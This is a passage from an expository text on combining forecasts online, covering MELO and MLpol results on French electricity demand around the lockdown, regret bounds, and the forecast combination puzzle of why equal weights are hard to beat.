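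| Method | Before the lockdown, 441 days | Lockdown, 56 days | Afterwards, 249 days | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model overall (additive model) | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 | 1,298 |
| MLpol on the seven models | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| Best single correction expert overall, chosen in hindsight | 658 | 1,168 | 585 | 688 |
| MLpol on the correction experts | 654 | 1,074 | 584 | 673 |
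| MELO | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |

MELO's overall error was 34.7% lower than that of MLpol on the seven models alone. The reduction was 9.8% before the lockdown, 55.7% during it and 36.1% afterwards.

The weighted combination of the seven models had a lower error than every one of its members in each of the three periods. Its regret, the usual standard for judging such a combination, was therefore negative throughout, and a forecaster who monitored only regret would have seen no problem. During the lockdown, the best member was the model that used yesterday's demand as its forecast, with an error of 2,626 MW.

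The corrections needed to forget old data. The correction expert that never forgets had an overall error of 1,163 MW, which was higher than the error from weighting the original models. The best nominal memory was about 1,000 days before the lockdown, 44 days during it and 3,400 days afterwards. MLpol adapted to this change without any information about the lockdown. During the 56 days of lockdown, it gave 88% of the weight to correction experts on average, half of it to those with memories below 100 days.

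Wang and colleagues resampled blocks of days to see how much the results depended on the test period. MELO's overall gain of 348 MW over weighting the seven models had a 95% interval of 186 to 528 MW. Its smaller leads over the best single correction expert and over MLpol on the correction experts could be due to chance. The evidence is therefore strong for correcting the forecasts, but weaker for also including many memories and the original models.

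They also compared MELO with TabICL, a foundation model for tables that received all the data up to the previous day. TabICL's overall error was 1,036 MW, or 723 MW with an added index of government restrictions. Three versions of the Kalman filter that adjust how fast they learn had errors of 681 to 723 MW when MLpol combined them with the seven models.

The test has one large break, and every method used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts. Frozen models also leave more error to correct than regularly retrained ones. But the gain also appears outside crises. In 2018, which Wang and colleagues used for validation with models trained on earlier years, MELO's error was 4.0% lower than that of MLpol on the models alone.

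### The guarantee and its assumptions

The theorem for MELO guarantees that its total squared error exceeds the lower of two benchmarks by at most an amount proportional to √(number of experts × number of days). The first benchmark is the total squared error of the best original model. The second is the total for any formula of the kind above whose coefficients change over time, plus a penalty for tracking the changes.

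The extra loss from tracking the changing coefficients has two parts. The first is proportional to the number of coefficients divided by the memory, because a short memory leaves few data for each coefficient. The second is proportional to the memory multiplied by the total distance the coefficients move. With a suitable range of memories, one of them comes close to the best balance between the two parts, even though nobody knows in advance how far the coefficients will move.

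The French results show the first part. Before the lockdown, the correction expert with a 20-day memory had a mean squared error 27% higher than the best correction expert's. It was effectively fitting eight coefficients to a few weeks of data.

The proof assumes that the forecasts, the outcomes and the fitted coefficients all stay within fixed limits. Forgetting doesn't ensure this for the coefficients, which can become very large if the models' forecasts move together for weeks, because recent data then hardly distinguish the models. Wang and colleagues checked the French run and found that the coefficients stayed small, apart from the intercept. The proof also clips extreme forecasts, unlike the experiments, and omits a small term that the program adds for numerical stability.

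### When the models make the same errors

MELO gained almost nothing on two other data sets. It reduced the error by 0.30% for air temperature at weather stations and by 0.24% for food delivery times, again compared with MLpol on the original models. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.97 for air temperature and 0.98 for delivery times, but 0.43 for the French models.

An intercept can correct a constant error that all the models share, but a shared error that changes unpredictably from one forecast to the next is hard to correct. If the models otherwise differ little, a regression on their forecasts can do little to improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the correlation between the models on validation data. They expect little gain above 0.95 and consider a larger gain plausible below 0.7, but these thresholds rest on only three data sets.

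Changing a model's settings doesn't necessarily make its errors different. Adding a deliberately untuned set of boosted trees to the two pools lowered the average error correlation by less than 0.01. A model that uses different information is more promising. In France, using yesterday's demand as the forecast was the least accurate of the seven models overall, but its errors had a low correlation with those of most of the others.

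### Why equal weights are hard to beat

When the models are similar, an equal-weight average, which ignores past errors, can do as well as carefully chosen weights. In the delivery data, MLpol's error was only 0.04% lower than the equal-weight average's. Economists call the frequent success of equal weights the forecast combination puzzle, a name from Stock and Watson's *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004). It's a puzzle because a method that searches for the best weights can choose equal ones, so it should do at least as well.

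The usual explanation is that the forecaster has to estimate the best weights, and the estimates are noisy. Let w be the weight of the first of two unbiased forecasts, y₁ and y₂, whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that if the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, the mean squared error of the combination is

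w²σ₁² + (1−w)²σ₂² + 2w(1−w)ρσ₁σ₂ + var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂),

where w in the first three terms is now the average of the estimated weight. The last term is the cost of the noise. It is zero for equal weights, which nobody has to estimate.

For example, suppose two models have typical errors of 30 and 32 MW, with a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the difference between their forecasts is 900 + 1,024 − 2 × 864 = 196. The best weight for the first model is 0.82, which gives a mean squared error of 893 MW², while equal weights give 913. Perfect weights could therefore reduce the mean squared error by at most 20 MW², or about 2%.

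The next table shows the effect of estimating the weights from past errors, assuming that these errors are independent and normally distributed. Bates and Granger's inverse-error weights ignore the correlation.

| Past errors available | Typical error in the estimated best weight | Mean squared error, estimated best weights | Inverse-error weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 | 938 | 910 | 913 |
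| 30 | 0.39 | 923 | 910 | 913 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 902 | 909 | 913 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 894 | 909 | 913 |

The estimated best weights overtake equal weights after about 46 observations. If the second model's typical error were 31 MW instead of 32, the possible gain would shrink to 5 and the break-even point would rise to about 180 observations, or 45 years of quarterly data. Inverse-error weights stay close to one half, so they lose little to noise but also gain little.

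A high correlation ρ makes the best weight harder to estimate. Kim and colleagues cite a result by Radchenko and colleagues (2023) that the variance of the estimate grows as 1/(1−ρ²). Once ρ exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger one, which is 0.94 in this example, the best weight for the worse model is negative. Restricting the weights to between 0 and 1, as Hedge does, then causes a small bias but greatly reduces the noise.

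Claeskens and colleagues checked the explanation with a million simulated series for each setting. They estimated the weights for two simple forecasts from 30 observations.

| Accuracy of the two models | Equal weights | Inverse-error weights | Estimated best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| One has more than twice the other's squared error | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

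Estimating the best weights raised the mean squared error by 3.5% when the models were equally accurate and lowered it by 16% when their accuracy was very unequal.

Noise in the weights may not fully explain the puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds structural breaks as an explanation, since weights that were best before a break may be poor after it. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes a study by Zischke and colleagues that contradicts the usual explanation. The study finds that in very large samples the variability of a combination's accuracy comes entirely from fitting the models, not from estimating the weights. In the example above, too, the extra error from noisy weights almost disappears after 1,000 observations, so the disagreement matters less for the short series on which economists usually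 observe the puzzle.

### Discounted weights in economics

Discounting is an old idea in this field. One of Bates and Granger's formulas from 1969 gives each model a weight proportional to

1 / (sum of its past squared errors, with recent errors counted more heavily),

and Stock and Watson used an updated version. These weights react much more gently than those of dHEDGE. For the models with typical errors of 30 and 32 MW, they are about 0.53 and 0.47 for any discounting factor. dHEDGE with γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 1/1,800 per MW² would settle near 0.80 and 0.20.

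Stock and Watson forecast output growth in seven countries with quarterly data from 1959 to 1999. Each individual forecast used one predictor, such as an interest rate, from up to 73 per country. These forecasts were unstable and on average did worse than a simple autoregression, but combinations of them often did better. The most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, reacted least to the recent performance of the individual forecasts. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) likewise summarises the result as favouring schemes with little or no adaptation to the data.

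This is a problem for dHEDGE, because discounting is meant for unstable forecasts. Discounting helps with instability only if a model that has done well recently tends to stay ahead for a while. If the ranking changes almost at random from quarter to quarter, recent errors are of little use for predicting the next quarter's ranking, and discounting adds noise to the weights without making them more relevant.

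### Newer evidence

The 2022 review still describes simple averages as hard to beat. In the M4 competition, which had 100,000 series, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. The review also cites a comparison on many data sets by Gastinger and colleagues (2021). The best method varied with the source of the data, but simple averages gave the largest gains overall.

However, a failure to beat equal weights is often weak evidence that equal weights are best. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated two models whose best weights were 0.25 and 0.75. They used half of each series to fit the models and weights, and the other half to compare the forecasts. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, a standard test detected the advantage over equal weights less than half the time. Frazier and colleagues also show that the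 puzzle disappears if the forecaster fits the models and the weights together in a single step. Hedge can't do this, because it treats the experts as black boxes.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) studies forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. If all the experts are equally good on average, the best fixed weights are those that maximize the experts' disagreement, and under one further condition those weights are equal. According to the paper, equal performance is a plausible default assumption when a forecaster can't tell the experts apart.

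The tests by Ballarin and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, are more favourable to unequal weights, which fits the simulations by Claeskens and colleagues. Ballarin and colleagues' networks differed widely in accuracy, and Lee and colleagues combined two very different kinds of model on long series. Stock and Watson, by contrast, had many weak, unstable forecasts and few observations.

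A forecaster can also drop the poorest models and average the rest. Diebold and Shin tried this on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Averages of selected subsets beat the mean and the median of all the forecasts and did about as well as the best forecaster chosen in hindsight.

### Why low regret does not settle it

The Hedge guarantee bounds the combination's loss relative to that of the best single expert, but the equal-weight average can beat every expert. If two models have typical errors of 30 MW and a correlation of 0.5, their average has a typical error of 26 MW. Putting all the weight on one model would give zero regret but a typical error of 30 MW.

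Hedge can put almost all the weight on one model by chance. Suppose the two models are equally accurate in the long run, and the difference between their hourly losses is random with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 2,500 hours, one of them will typically be about 5 points ahead through luck alone. With β = 0.5, that model has 97% of the weight, and the combination's typical error is 29.6 MW. The combination's regret is slightly negative, but it has lost almost all the benefit of averaging.

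The equal-weight average of two models beats the better one only if the worse one's typical error is below a limit, which depends on the correlation between their errors. The limit is 73% above the better model's error if the errors are uncorrelated, 30% above it if the correlation is 0.5, and 5% above it if the correlation is 0.9. Highly correlated models can fall on either side of this limit. In Wang and colleagues' delivery data, the equal-weight average had an error 0.3% lower than the best model's, and in their weather data it was 0.6% higher.

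### Adding the average to the pool

The simplest remedy is to add the equal-weight average as another expert. The guarantee then also covers regret against the average, with ln K replaced by ln(K + 1) in the bound. With three models, the tuned bound over 720 hours rises from 20 to 22, and the bound on total regret for squared error, with forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, rises from 2.2 to 2.8. With 100 models, the increase is negligible.

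Adding the equal-weight average as an expert doesn't widen the range of the forecasts, so it can't correct errors that all the models share. It does give Hedge a single expert that represents equal weighting. If the average keeps beating the individual models, it gains weight like any other expert, whereas Fixed Share pulls the weights towards equality whatever the losses.

MLpol, as Wang and colleagues use it, already has such a guarantee. It credits an expert whenever moving the combined forecast slightly towards that expert's forecast would have reduced the error, so an expert can gain weight by offsetting the others' errors. The resulting bound applies to every fixed weighted average of the experts. With 23 experts, the overhead in the bound is nearly five times smaller when the comparison is with the equal-weight average than when it is with a single expert.

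Adding the equal-weight average as an extra expert offers little protection on a short series if it starts with the same weight as each model. Suppose three models and their average forecast 40 quarters, with squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average has a mean squared error of 0.010. With equal starting weights, the guarantee only limits the combination's mean squared error to 0.079. If the average starts with 90% of the weight and the models share the rest equally, this limit falls to 0.015, but the bound on total regret against any single model rises from 2.8 to 6.8. Giving the average most of the starting weight is reasonable when the models are similar and nobody has strong evidence that one of them is better.
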